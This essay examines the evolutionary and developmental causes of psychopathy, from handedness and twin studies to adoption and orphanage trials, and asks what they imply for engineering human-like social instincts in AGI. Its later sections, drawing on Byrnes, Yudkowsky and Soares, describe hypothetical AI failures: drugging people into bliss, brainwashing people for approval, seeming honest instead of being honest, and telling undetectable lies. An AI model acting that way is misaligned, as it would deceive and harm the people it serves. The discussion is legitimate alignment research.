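| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | No difference | Higher |
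| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23) | Lower | No difference |
| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | 95 | −0.10 (−0.80 to 0.61) | No difference | Higher |

The predictions for offenders look odd because prisons hold many people with other disorders. If psychopaths are healthy, they should be right-handed more often than other prisoners.

Pullman and colleagues conclude that they found no support for the disorder view and some for the adaptation view. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the adaptation view mostly predicts no difference in handedness, and small studies often miss differences that exist. The difference in handedness between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is about 0.24. The interval for the community samples includes 0.24, even after the researchers reduced the influence of one very large study. So psychopathy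 could be as closely linked to handedness as schizophrenia is, and these data might not show it. The adaptation view did predict a difference among offenders, but none appeared.

The group also reports that offenders with more of the cold, manipulative traits of Factor 1 were more often right-handed, by 0.27 standard deviations. This would be interesting if it held up, since Factor 1 is closest to a lack of caring. But the result comes from 206 people in three samples, after the researchers removed a fourth sample as an outlier. That sample had 420 people, about two thirds of the total. With it included, the difference is 0.10 in the opposite direction and could easily be zero.

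A normal rate of right-handedness can't show that a condition is healthy. Packheiser, Borawski and colleagues (2025), in *Handedness in Mental and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, analysed 402 data sets covering 202,434 people and found that people with a mental or neurodevelopmental disorder had 1.46 times the usual odds of not being right-handed. The link was stronger for conditions that begin early in life or affect language. But earlier studies had found no link for depression, which is clearly a disorder.

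The difference in left-handedness between people with schizophrenia and psychopaths may be much smaller than the figures Pullman and colleagues cite suggest. In one study they cite, 40% of patients with schizophrenia were left-handed, while in another only 8% of psychopathic offenders were. But Packheiser and colleagues found that schizophrenia multiplies the odds of left-handedness by only 1.37. If 10.6% of the general population is left-handed, that implies about 14% of people with schizophrenia are.

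Other physical signs show a similar pattern. Lalumière and colleagues reported in 2001 that offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer complications around birth. Psychopathic offenders were also about as physically symmetrical as non-offenders, while other offenders were less symmetrical. If these results are sound, they count against the idea that psychopaths have suffered general damage to the developing brain. They are weaker evidence against a role for mutations, because a fault confined to the circuits behind guilt or sympathy need not affect a person's birth, symmetry or writing hand, just as haemophilia doesn't.

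### Do psychopaths spare their relatives?

If psychopathy is a strategy for exploiting other people, it should work better when the victims are not relatives, because robbing or injuring a brother harms someone who carries many of the same genes. People whose violence results from mental illness, by contrast, are more likely than other violent people to attack their own families.

Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, tested this with the files of 289 violent men whom a psychiatric centre in Ontario had assessed. Raters used the files to score each man on the PCL-R, and 109 reached the researchers' cut-off of 25. Of the victims, 32 were the offender's parents, children or full siblings, 9 were more distant relatives, and 248 were not genetically related to him, including wives and stepchildren. The higher a man's score, the less likely he was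 to have attacked a relative (*p* < 0.001).

One possible explanation is that psychopaths had fewer relatives within reach. They did not live further from their birthplaces than the other men, but they were less likely to have been living with family. When the researchers left out the 49 men who had lived with relatives, the pattern was much weaker and no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). They also considered whether the pattern arose because psychopaths commit more sexual assaults and most people avoid sex with relatives, but it remained after they removed the 53 sexual assaults.

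Leedom and Hartoonian Almas accepted the data but objected that sparing relatives from violence is not the same as helping them, and that psychopaths may harm their families in other ways. Krupp and colleagues answered that a strategy only has to direct the worst harm away from relatives, and that violence affects fitness more than most other behaviour does. They had already acknowledged that the smaller harms might add up, for example if a psychopath ruined his family's reputation.

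A bigger problem is that the study compares shares of victims, not rates of attack. Suppose that in some period 1,000 psychopathic men attack 10 relatives and 90 other people, while 1,000 ordinary men attack 2 relatives and 8 other people. The psychopaths attack relatives five times as often, but they seem to spare their families because relatives make up only 10% of their victims, compared with 20% of the other men's. A study that includes only violent men can't detect the difference in rates, and the number of relatives harmed is what would affect the survival of a psychopath's genes.

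The non-psychopaths used for comparison may also have attacked relatives more often than violent men in general do. A minority of the men in the sample had conditions such as schizophrenia, and a man who kills his mother is probably more likely to be sent for a psychiatric assessment than one who kills a rival in a bar.

If the result holds despite these problems, psychopaths retain some of the restraint towards relatives that other people have. Krupp and colleagues think it would be strange for a developmental fault to wipe out guilt and empathy but leave this restraint intact. They may be right, but faults often affect one ability and not another. The finding would be better evidence against a general breakdown of social instincts than for the claim that selection favoured the loss of guilt.

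### Do psychopaths have more children?

Counting descendants is the most direct way to find out whether a trait raises or lowers fitness. The mutation theory predicts that psychopaths have fewer descendants than other people. Mealey's theory predicts about the same number once psychopathy has reached its stable frequency, as in the 1% row of the first table. If psychopaths had more, it would mean that psychopathy was still spreading.

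Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, surveyed 690 Croatian adults, chosen to represent the population. The survey measured psychopathy with seven questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, and also measured narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism (pleasure in hurting people). In a model that adjusted for these other traits and for age, sex, education, social status and town size, people had about 19% more children for each extra point of psychopathy. People with higher psychopathy scores also tended to have their first child at a younger age. Sadism was associated with fewer children and a later first child. The results did not differ between men and women, although in some versions of the theory psychopathy mainly benefits men.

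Without these adjustments, the correlation between psychopathy and number of children was −0.01. Some adjustments, such as the one for age, are clearly justified. Younger people tend to score higher on psychopathy and have had less time to have children, so leaving out age could hide a real advantage. Adjusting for sadism is more questionable. The two traits had a correlation of 0.55, and if a psychopath is also cruel, any effect of his cruelty on how many children he has is part of his actual reproductive success. Međedović and Hromatko describe their evidence on psychopathy as less conclusive than their evidence on sadism.

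The study is also about mild differences, since a sample of 690 adults would include about seven psychopaths if the true rate were 1%. Studies of offenders come closer to the clinical group, and Krupp and colleagues cite several in which psychopathic men had at least as many children as other offenders. But other offenders are a poor comparison group for judging whether a trait lowered fitness, because they may have more or fewer children than average.

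Detecting the modest reproductive disadvantage in the mutation model would require far more data. Suppose psychopaths had 10% fewer children than other people. In the Croatian sample, the average was 1.36 children with a standard deviation of 1.14, so the gap would be 0.14 children, or 0.12 standard deviations. A study would need about 550 psychopaths to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, even with an unlimited comparison group. If 1% of adults are psychopaths, finding that many would mean assessing about 55,000 people. No existing study could have ruled out a disadvantage large enough for mutation-selection balance to work.

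Children also have to survive. *Mortality in offspring with parental criminal convictions* (Berg, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2026) followed 4.2 million people born in Sweden between 1973 and 2013. Those with a convicted parent were more likely to die at every stage of life studied. Adjusted for the parents' education and other factors, their risk was 11 to 39% higher in infancy and 12 to 78% higher between the ages of 10 and 19, depending on which parent had the conviction and whether the crime was violent. Most people with a conviction are not psychopaths, so this is only indirect evidence about psychopaths' children.

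In modern Sweden the difference hardly affects the number of descendants, because so few children die. In the registers, about 0.6% of children whose parents had no convictions died before the age of 20, compared with 0.8% of those with a violently convicted parent. The same relative risk would have mattered much more in the past. If 40% of children died before adulthood, a 30% higher risk would raise that to 52%, leaving a fifth fewer survivors. That would more than cancel out having 19% more births. Nobody knows whether psychopaths' children faced a risk of that size in the past, since the causes of death today include road accidents and other modern dangers.

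Contraception, prisons and child support have all changed how psychopathy affects the number of children people have, so counting children today can't settle whether the relevant genes spread over many past generations. If psychopathy does now increase fertility, as the Croatian model suggests, that would fit neither the mutation theory nor a population already at Mealey's stable frequency.

### What becomes of the error rate

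The evidence does not strongly favour any of the theories, and more than one could be right, since some psychopaths might owe their temperament to an old strategy and others to new mutations. But the claim that evolution has an error rate of 1% means very different things under different theories.

If Mealey is right about primary sociopaths, selection has kept them and they are not errors. Their share of the population would depend on how many cheats could succeed among honest people, just as the number of small male sunfish depends on the number of nests. The error rate would be the share of people who lack caring even though selection favoured it in them. That could be far below 1%, and no one has tried to separate the two groups in a survey.

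If psychopathy is a by-product, selection would have favoured boldness or dominance because these traits benefited most people, and the disadvantage of also producing an uncaring 1% would have been too small to outweigh that benefit. Whether to call psychopaths errors depends on whether a particular mechanism in them is broken, which researchers have not established.

Psychopaths are failures in the sense the pessimist needs only if the mutation theory is right, and even then new failures occur in far fewer than 1% of births. In the version with 50 genes, selection removes a tenth of all cases in each generation, and new mutations replace that tenth by affecting one birth in a thousand. The other nine tenths of psychopaths inherited a mutation that arose in an ancestor.

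The millions of years of evolution matter little in either Mealey's model or the mutation model, because both describe a balance, and once a population reaches it, more time changes nothing. In the mutation model with a 10% reduction in fitness, the gap between the current rate and the stable one shrinks by a tenth each generation, so it almost disappears within 50 generations, or a little over a thousand years. A rate of 1% after millions of years is therefore no more discouraging than the same rate after two thousand years.

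## Do the failures come from genes, development or upbringing?

Every psychopath developed from a particular genome in particular circumstances. Someone copying human social instincts into a machine would want to know where that development goes wrong. The instincts themselves need the most care if the problem is in the genes, but the machine's experiences matter more if the problem is in the upbringing.

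Clinicians don't diagnose psychopathy in children, so most of the evidence is about callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion) in children and adolescents. *Understanding the development of psychopathy* (Viding and McCrory, 2017) treats these traits as a sign of higher risk of psychopathy in adulthood. They can't be much more than that, because if 1% of adults are psychopaths, at most a tenth of the most callous 10% of children can become psychopaths.

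### What twin studies measure

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home, so if identical twins are more alike in callousness, genes are the likeliest reason. Write *i* for the correlation between identical twins and *f* for the correlation between fraternal twins. A rough calculation then splits the differences between children into three parts:

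- genes: 2(*i* − *f*)
- anything else that makes children in the same family alike: 2*f* − *i*
- everything that makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement: 1 − *i*

In *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026) used parents' ratings of 6,743 pairs of seven-year-old British twins. The ratings correlated at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins, which implies that genes account for 56% of the differences between children, the shared home for 9%, and whatever makes identical twins differ for 35%. The group's own statistical model gave 59%, 7% and 34%. In 598 twin pairs from poorer neighbourhoods in Michigan, the best model attributed 51% to genes, 49% to whatever makes identical twins differ, and nothing to the shared home.

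The genetic part is called heritability. Tomlinson and colleagues cite an earlier review that put it between 36 and 67% for callous-unemotional traits in childhood and adolescence. For *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (2020), Takahashi, Pease and colleagues had mothers rate these traits in 8,958 pairs of twins four times between the ages of 7 and 16. Heritability was 76.5% for the children's starting level but 43.6% for how much they changed afterwards.

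These studies cover the whole range of children, whereas the argument from one percent is about the extreme. In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and colleagues had teachers rate 3,687 pairs of twins and looked at children at least 1.3 standard deviations above average, roughly the top tenth. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the heritability for this group as 67%, meaning that genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between these children's average score and the average for all the children. Among badly behaved children, genes also mattered much more for the callous ones than for the rest. However, most of the British studies draw on the same national group of twins, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

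### What heritability does not mean

Heritability describes differences between people in one population at one time, so a heritability of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of a particular child's coldness comes from genes. If every family treated its children exactly the same way, heritability would rise, because fewer of the remaining differences could come from upbringing.

Heritability also doesn't measure how much caring depends on genes in the first place. People have ten fingers because of their genes, but most of those with fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers has a low heritability. Caring might likewise need inherited circuits in everyone, whether its heritability were 5% or 95%. Twin studies therefore give little direct support to Byrnes's claim that prosocial motivation grows from innate drives, and opposite results would not have weakened it much.

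### Identical twins who differ

Suppose that callousness follows a normal curve and that a child is in the most callous 1%. The correlations in Tomlinson and colleagues' samples imply how often the child's twin would be there too:

| Relation to the child in the top 1% | Correlation | Chance of also being in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin (Britain) | 0.65 | 22% |
| Identical twin (Michigan) | 0.46 | 11% |
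| Fraternal twin (Britain) | 0.37 | 8% |
| Unrelated child | 0 | 1% |

So even on the higher figure, 78% of these children would have an identical twin below the cut-off. The same genome, usually in the same home, can give either outcome. But the twin would seldom be especially warm. On the British correlation, the twins of children in the top 1% for callousness would average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, higher than about 96% of children.

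The true numbers could be higher or lower. The British questionnaire had only seven items, and the answers to them were weakly correlated. A noisy test makes twins look more different than they are. But the same parent usually rated both twins, which could have the opposite effect.

Twin studies can't show what makes identical twins differ either. One twin may have had a worse illness, a crueller teacher or different friends. Some of the difference is probably chance, since genes don't specify every connection between nerve cells, and even identical twins have different fingerprints.

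Individual experience or chance seems to matter more in anxious children. In both samples, the differences in callousness between identical twins grew with the child's anxiety. In the simpler model of the British sample, genes account for about 87% of the variation in callousness among the least anxious children and about 49% among those halfway up the anxiety scale. The 49% figure is less secure, because the genetic trend changed direction in a model that also let the effect of the shared home vary. The effect of individual experience or chance grew with anxiety in every version of the model.

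This fits a theory that callousness is inherited in children with little anxiety, while anxious children become callous by going numb in response to trauma. The theory resembles Mealey's division of sociopaths into primary and secondary types. Tomlinson and colleagues did not measure trauma, so they could not check whether it was responsible.

### Looking for the genes

Researchers have had much less success finding the particular genes. *Role of Callous and Unemotional (CU) Traits on the Development of Youth*, a 2021 review, repeats Viding and McCrory's statement that nobody had linked any gene to the development of psychopathy.

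The best-known candidate is a variant of *MAO-A*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down several of the brain's chemical messengers. In *Born this way?*, Frazier, Ferreira and Gonzales (2019) found eight studies of it. All eight linked the less active variant to psychopathic or antisocial traits, but only two found a clear difference in core psychopathic traits. The later studies they reviewed did not confirm a famous 2002 result that the variant did harm mainly in people with a hard childhood. They note that only 17 of 50 biological studies of psychopathic and antisocial traits had measured anything about the participants' environment.

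High heritability is compatible with the failure to find specific genes if thousands of variants each have a tiny effect. A genome-wide study tests so many variants at once that it needs very strong evidence to single one out. Detecting a variant that explains 0.01% of the differences between people would take about 400,000 participants. Researchers can still add up many weak effects into a score for each person. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 survey of work on early conduct problems, describes a trial in which a parenting programme helped children whose scores put them at high genetic risk of bad behaviour, but made no difference to those at low risk.

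This is disappointing for an engineer, because although selection has left a lot of genetic variation in callousness, by whichever of the routes already discussed, nobody can use that variation to identify the circuits where caring goes wrong.

### Does warm parenting help?

Children with harsh parents are more callous on average, but the harshness may not be the cause. Parents also pass on their genes, and a cold or defiant child can provoke harsh treatment. According to the *Annual Research Review*, children's own genes account for over 40% of the variation in how harshly their parents treat them.

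Comparing identical twins rules out genes as the explanation for differences between them. MSUToday reports that Rebecca Waller and colleagues studied 227 pairs and found that the twin who got harsher and less affectionate treatment was more likely to show aggression and callous-unemotional traits. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* looked at 109 pairs from the same project, mostly in adolescence, and found the same pattern, but mainly when one person had rated both the parenting and the child. A mother who is fed up with one twin may well describe herself as harsher to that twin and the twin as colder. The method also doesn't show which came first, because a twin who is colder for some accidental reason could provoke the harshness.

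The effects are also small. In *The etiology of the association between parental nurturance and youth antisocial behavior*, differences in how harshly identical twins were treated correlated at about 0.19 with differences in their antisocial behaviour, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children's Callous-Unemotional Traits*, a 2024 study of 9,260 pairs of twins, found that genes strongly influenced how callousness developed and that negative parenting had only a small environmental effect.

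Adoption studies are more encouraging. The Early Growth and Development Study follows 561 American children adopted within days of birth, so the children did not inherit their genes from the people raising them. If a birth mother had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, her child tended to be more callous at 27 months, by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the mother's history. Observers also filmed adoptive mothers tidying up toys with the child at 18 months, and each extra standard deviation of praise from the mother went with 0.19 standard deviations less callousness.

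The two effects also interacted. The link between birth mother and child was 0.24 when adoptive mothers gave little praise, but only 0.01 when they gave a lot. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a similar result for risk inherited through fearlessness.

Small average effects can matter a good deal at the extreme. If praise causes the difference, the effect lasts, and every family gives one standard deviation more praise, the share of people beyond the current 1% cut-off would fall to about 0.6%. Those are big assumptions, because the evidence comes from a three-minute task and from ratings of two-year-olds, few of whom had serious problems.

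### Romanian orphanages

The only randomised evidence about severe neglect comes from a study of 136 children in institutions in Bucharest, reported in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015). At an average age of 22 months, half were randomly assigned to trained foster parents, and the rest stayed under the usual arrangements. By age 12, children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average than children who never had. Among boys, the foster care group was less callous than the other group.

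Having a caregiver who responded when they were distressed helped the boys, but the caregiver's warmth did not account for the improvement. This may be a clue about what social instincts need from the outside world, though it comes from one trial in which researchers could assess only 95 of the 136 children at age 12.

*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a 2023 review, gives a more mixed account of the same trial. With boys and girls combined, average scores did not differ significantly between children with and without foster care. Children without foster care were 7.2 times as likely to score more than two standard deviations above the sample's mean. But this ratio is very imprecise, because only about three of the 145 children would score that high if scores were normally distributed.

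A separate study followed other Romanian orphans adopted by British families and found no link between how long a child had spent in an institution and callousness at 15. Viding and McCrory (2012), in *Why should we care about measuring callous–unemotional traits in children?*, suggest that callousness after such deprivation may have different causes from the inherited kind, partly because it lacks the usual overlap with antisocial behaviour.

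The review also describes a study using the PCL-R itself, in which 8.5% of a group of young Canadian women who had been in foster care scored above 30, many times the rate among women in general. But children rarely enter care at random, and many of these women may have inherited a higher risk from the parents who mistreated them. The review adds that many children with a history of care have ordinary levels of empathy. Even very bad childhoods seem to leave most people's concern for others largely intact.

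### Do some societies produce fewer psychopaths?

If the rate of psychopathy varied widely between societies, a society's conditions would have to matter more than the parenting studies suggest, but the Western household surveys can't show whether it does. Tomlinson and colleagues mention research showing that the core features of callousness are broadly similar across cultures, but those features could still be twice as common in one place as in another.

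High heritability within Britain doesn't rule out large differences between countries. If a farmer sows the same mixed bag of seed in a rich field and a poor one, genes may explain most of the differences in height within each field, while the difference in average height between the two fields comes entirely from the soil. Even a small difference in average callousness between societies could greatly change how many people are extremely callous. If callousness follows a normal curve and one society's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher than another's, about 2% of its people would be above a cut-off that 1% reach in the other.

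### The counterparts in a machine

Each source of human differences has a rough counterpart in a brain-like AGI:

| In humans | In a machine | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic variation | Differences in the written reward function | Copies of one program all have the same code |
| Chance in development | Randomness in training | Engineers can control or repeat it |
| Upbringing | Training experience | The machine goes on learning in the world |

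The match between genes and the reward function is the loosest, because genes influence the whole brain, including the parts that learn. Some inherited callousness may therefore come from how people learn and not from what their brainstems reward. An engineer might copy the drives perfectly and still get a callous machine because its learning system was different.

Machines also vary differently from people. Suppose a laboratory trains 100 machines with the same code and three turn out not to care about anyone. The heritability of caring among them is zero, because their code doesn't vary. But the code could still be to blame in a way that a twin study of machines would miss, since a stronger drive to care might have survived whatever went wrong in those three.

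The identical twins are the best human model for these 100 machines. The same starting instructions can lead to different adults, so getting the innate part right once may not be enough. In a machine, the sources of chance would include the random numbers that set its initial state and the order of its experiences, and repeated training runs of existing models do differ somewhat. But the twin correlations can't be used to estimate how large the differences would be, because a company could give two machines exactly the same experiences, and twins never have exactly the same experiences.

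Engineers could also vary either the random numbers or the experiences while keeping the other fixed, an experiment that researchers can't do on people. If they had a reliable test of caring, they might know more within months about why one machine cares and another doesn't than psychologists know about the same difference between twins.

Upbringing is a closer match in one respect, because a child's temperament affects how parents behave, and a machine's behaviour would affect how its trainers responded to it. A small early difference could grow in both cases. But training need not resemble a childhood, and developers control only part of it. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning after release, as grown children do when they move to a distant city and drop some of their parents' habits. His starting assumption is that, after long enough, the AGI's behaviour will depend mostly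 on its innate drives and on what the world rewards.

### Raising an AI in a loving family

Byrnes thinks that bringing up an AI as a much-loved child, as people often suggest, cannot make it care if it lacks the innate drives. As well as the wolves and chimpanzees, he gives the example of bringing up a rock this way. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, who argued that children respond to kindness because they inherit machinery for doing so, which a programmer would have to write for an AI. Yudkowsky thought it would be easier to write a machine that was kind from the start than one that became kind if its parents treated it well.

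The research on children fits this view but can't test it, because all the children studied presumably had some social instincts, even those at high inherited risk. Praise in the adoption study may have made up for a weak drive, but that doesn't mean it could replace a missing one. Wolves and chimpanzees are a somewhat better comparison, although they have social instincts too.

Jilk and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), make a more careful proposal: reverse-engineer the human social instincts and install them before raising the machine in a loving family. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work as a source of experience. He agrees that upbringing matters once the drives are there, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life. Upbringing could matter even more for a machine that takes irreversible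 actions early, or that rewrites itself to make its childhood wishes permanent.

His main doubt is practical. If a brain-like AGI could run 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, it could live through 20 years in about a week. If its training also required 5,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, that would take 30 weeks even without breaks, and engineers might need many attempts. Teams that didn't raise their AGI in a family would have a large head start.

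Byrnes suggests that a machine might learn mostly by watching people, for example in sped-up videos with labels showing which characters deserve admiration. The Bucharest trial gives some reason for caution, because the boys seemed to benefit from having an adult who responded to them, which a video doesn't do. But a machine may have no equivalent of an orphan's need for comfort. Whether it would need a responsive parent depends on which instincts the engineers copied and how experience shapes them.

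## Would engineered social instincts fail more or less often than human ones?

No one has built machines with human social instincts, so we can't count how many turn out uncaring. We can only forecast, by considering what engineers would copy and what could go better or worse than it does in people. The most detailed proposal comes from Byrnes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he picks out two innate rewards that he thinks lead to much of human kindness, then describes several ways a machine with both could still end in disaster.

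### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure people get from thinking that a friend is happy and the displeasure they get from thinking that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way, but only when the friend is thinking about the person who gets the reward. When a woman helps her brother move house, her pleasure at his relief is Sympathy Reward, and her pleasure at his gratitude towards her is Approval Reward. If she later helps a stranger anonymously, nobody will thank her, but she may still take pride in being the sort of person who helps. Byrnes thinks this pride grows out of Approval Reward, because people learn to imagine approval from someone who isn't there.

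Both rewards have a reversed version for enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes people want their enemies to suffer, and Provocation Reward makes them want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave these two out of a machine. The scheme is his hypothesis about how the brain works, and he says the oversimplified version summarizes a more complicated circuit.

A machine with only one of the two rewards behind human kindness would be dangerous. With Sympathy Reward alone, it would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. A machine that wanted only admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. In humans the two rewards restrain each other. Most people would not force a friend into permanent bliss, partly because they take pride in respecting what the friend wants.

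Engineers would therefore have to get the relative strengths right. Byrnes argues that a workable setting should exist. A strong enough Sympathy Reward overrides every other motive and a weak enough one does nothing, so somewhere in between it should matter without taking over. He admits that nobody knows where that setting is. His argument also doesn't show that the workable range is wide, and engineers could easily miss a narrow one.

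### How a faithful copy could still go wrong

People seem to have innate detectors that respond to other people's faces, gait, speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between, and some care about the feelings of flies. A machine whose detectors were too narrow could be as indifferent to humans as most humans are to bacteria, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

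Engineers have an advantage here, since ordinary software can already recognise human speech, and Byrnes would tune a machine's detectors only to people. He expects animals to benefit because people will want them to. But recognising a human being is only part of the problem, since the colonial officials in the Congo could easily recognise human faces. Byrnes thinks people constantly choose, without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, and that the choice depends partly on which feels better.

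Kindness might also depend on people having roughly equal power. Byrnes says he is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This works because an ordinary person always has some chance of getting caught. A superintelligent machine could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and imagining getting caught would not deter it from telling them.

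Byrnes's best reply comes from examining his own motives. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he disagrees with them openly. So he thinks his honesty comes mostly from pride in being honest. People also behave well for the imagined approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they can brainwash. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if engineers set them up in a particular way.

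Suppose engineers make a machine want the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh will approve when the machine is honest and also when it only seems honest. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn, because his immediate reaction depends on how honest the machine seems. Byrnes would rather have the machine's pride grow out of something it already enjoys. A machine that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing the same. Byrnes believes he became honest this way himself, but that is one case, and he is still unsure of the mechanism.

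The 1% figure leaves out most failures of this kind because it comes from people who live among others of similar power. If ordinary kindness depends on that similarity, a perfect copy of a kind person's instincts could fail far more than 1% of the time.

Byrnes still worries that a machine's desire for a result may slowly override its desire to behave decently. A machine that wanted maximum pleasure for everyone, and also respected social norms, might shift the norms little by little until they allowed what it wanted. It need not plan this, just as nobody planned most changes in human culture. But a far-sighted machine that cared about norms should notice the drift and object to it. Byrnes thinks the drift is a possible failure in practice, but that the problem is not unsolvable in principle.

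### What an incomplete copy would do

All these problems could arise even if engineers copied both rewards correctly, which would be hard. The machine would need concepts that match human emotions, with labels that the reward function could use. It would have to apply those concepts whenever it paid attention to a person, and the resulting thoughts would have to trigger the reward. For the labels, Byrnes leans towards having the machine watch many videos of people, then searching it for the concepts it has formed. A complete working model of human emotions would help, but he doesn't know how anyone could get one soon.

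In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that a machine with four fifths of the human circuitry would be about four fifths as kind. Any highly capable AI needs some way to find actions that work. One way is to want a certain outcome and search for whatever brings it about, but such a search finds loopholes. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

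Byrnes says programmers who have built systems of this kind know from experience that the systems are ruthless unless somebody prevents it, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to prevent it in a very capable one. On this view, a powerful search could exploit even a small gap in the copied instincts, so the machine wouldn't merely resemble a slightly cold person.

People also make plans and learn from rewards, and most of them are not ruthless. Human social instincts must therefore be able to keep planning and reward learning from leading to ruthlessness, at least at human levels of ability. They also seem to tolerate a lot of variation in temperament and upbringing. This is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of variation found among humans, so it offers little evidence about what would happen if engineers left out a part they didn't know existed.

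A social-instinct AGI would lack some of the human circuitry, and it would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community. It might also have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a skull. Its designers therefore couldn't just look at how humans behave. They would need to know how each drive combines with experience to produce moral feelings, knowledge that Byrnes compares to a whole textbook that nobody has written.

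*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), a proposal much like his, treats the difference in intelligence as less of a problem. It argues that adding intelligence to the right drives shouldn't spoil them, because more intelligent people are no less kind on average, and some studies find that they are slightly kinder. Byrnes doesn't see an obvious link between intelligence and kindness either, but he would hesitate to extrapolate far beyond humans. A very intelligent machine would probably also be very powerful. When a reader asked whether human kindness is stable only among people of similar power, the proposal's author admitted not having thought much about it.

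### Is human variation good or bad news?

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss how much people's values differ. They write that this diversity would be "a bad sign" if natural selection were an engineer hoping to build a species that reliably pursued one outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human kindness depended on a lucky shortcut. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains were similar, each could use their own as a template. Imagining another person's feelings also stirred some of their own, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people without using itself as a template. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species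 cared about outsiders like us, and they think such caring is much less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI.

The argument about the shortcut applies mainly to an AI that nobody has given social instincts. Someone who copied the instincts would be deliberately putting in what first arose by a lucky accident. The point about variation also has an answer, since selection has no aims and so the differences between people aren't a failed attempt to make everyone alike. Still, copying a process that produces such different people is worrying if the first result has to be right.

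Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same variation. Among 1,024 people, the most caring person will be far more caring than the median one (about 3.2 standard deviations above average, if caring follows a normal curve). Finding that person takes only ten rounds of discarding the less caring half, so a modest amount of selection produces a large improvement. By contrast, people hardly vary in how well they can fly, and no amount of selection among them would produce someone who could. Pope thinks that if caring were very hard to improve, people would vary in it much less than they do.

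A participant in the same discussion pointed out that variation alone isn't enough. Minds picked at random from all possible minds would vary enormously, and hardly any would care about us. Pope's method needs a process that already works most of the time and a good test. If test scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with real caring, the top scorer among 1,024 people would be about one standard deviation above average in caring, instead of 3.2 with a perfect test.

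Whether variation is good news therefore depends on how many attempts the engineers get. Copying could also remove most of it. In the British twin study, whatever makes identical twins differ accounted for about 35% of the variation in callousness among seven-year-olds. Suppose that every machine had the same drives and much the same upbringing, so that only this 35% remained. The spread would shrink to 59% of the human one, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The table assumes normal curves and keeps the cut-off that 1% of humans exceed:

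| Average callousness of the machines, compared with humans | Failures with the human spread | Failures with the smaller spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 0.04% | Almost none |
| The same | 1% | 0.004% |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 9% | 1.2% |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 37% | 29% |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 75% | 87% |

If the engineers matched the average person, failures would fall from one in 100 to about one in 24,000. If they missed by three standard deviations toward callousness, almost nine machines in ten would fail. That is more than would fail with the wider human spread, because fewer machines would turn out well by chance. Nobody knows whether a machine's callousness would fit on this scale, but if it did, the accuracy of the design would matter much more than the human failure rate.

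### What engineers can change

Pope and his colleague Alex Turner think alignment researchers have neglected humans as evidence. They argue that anyone who wants to know how a mind can come to care about something should start with minds that do. Humans regularly come to care about things, so there must be a mechanism behind it that researchers could find. A mathematical theory of an ideal agent doesn't guarantee that such a mechanism exists. In their view, it is not enough to say that evolution selected for empathy, because that doesn't explain how empathy develops in a living person.

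People often compare engineering social instincts to achieving flight. Engineers built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds, and aeroplanes use the same aerodynamics to lift far more than any bird can. On unequal power, a supporter of this approach points to vegans, who care about animals that can do nothing for them in return. Engineers would have to find out how caring about the weak arises in the people who already do it and reproduce that in one machine, rather than make a whole species care.

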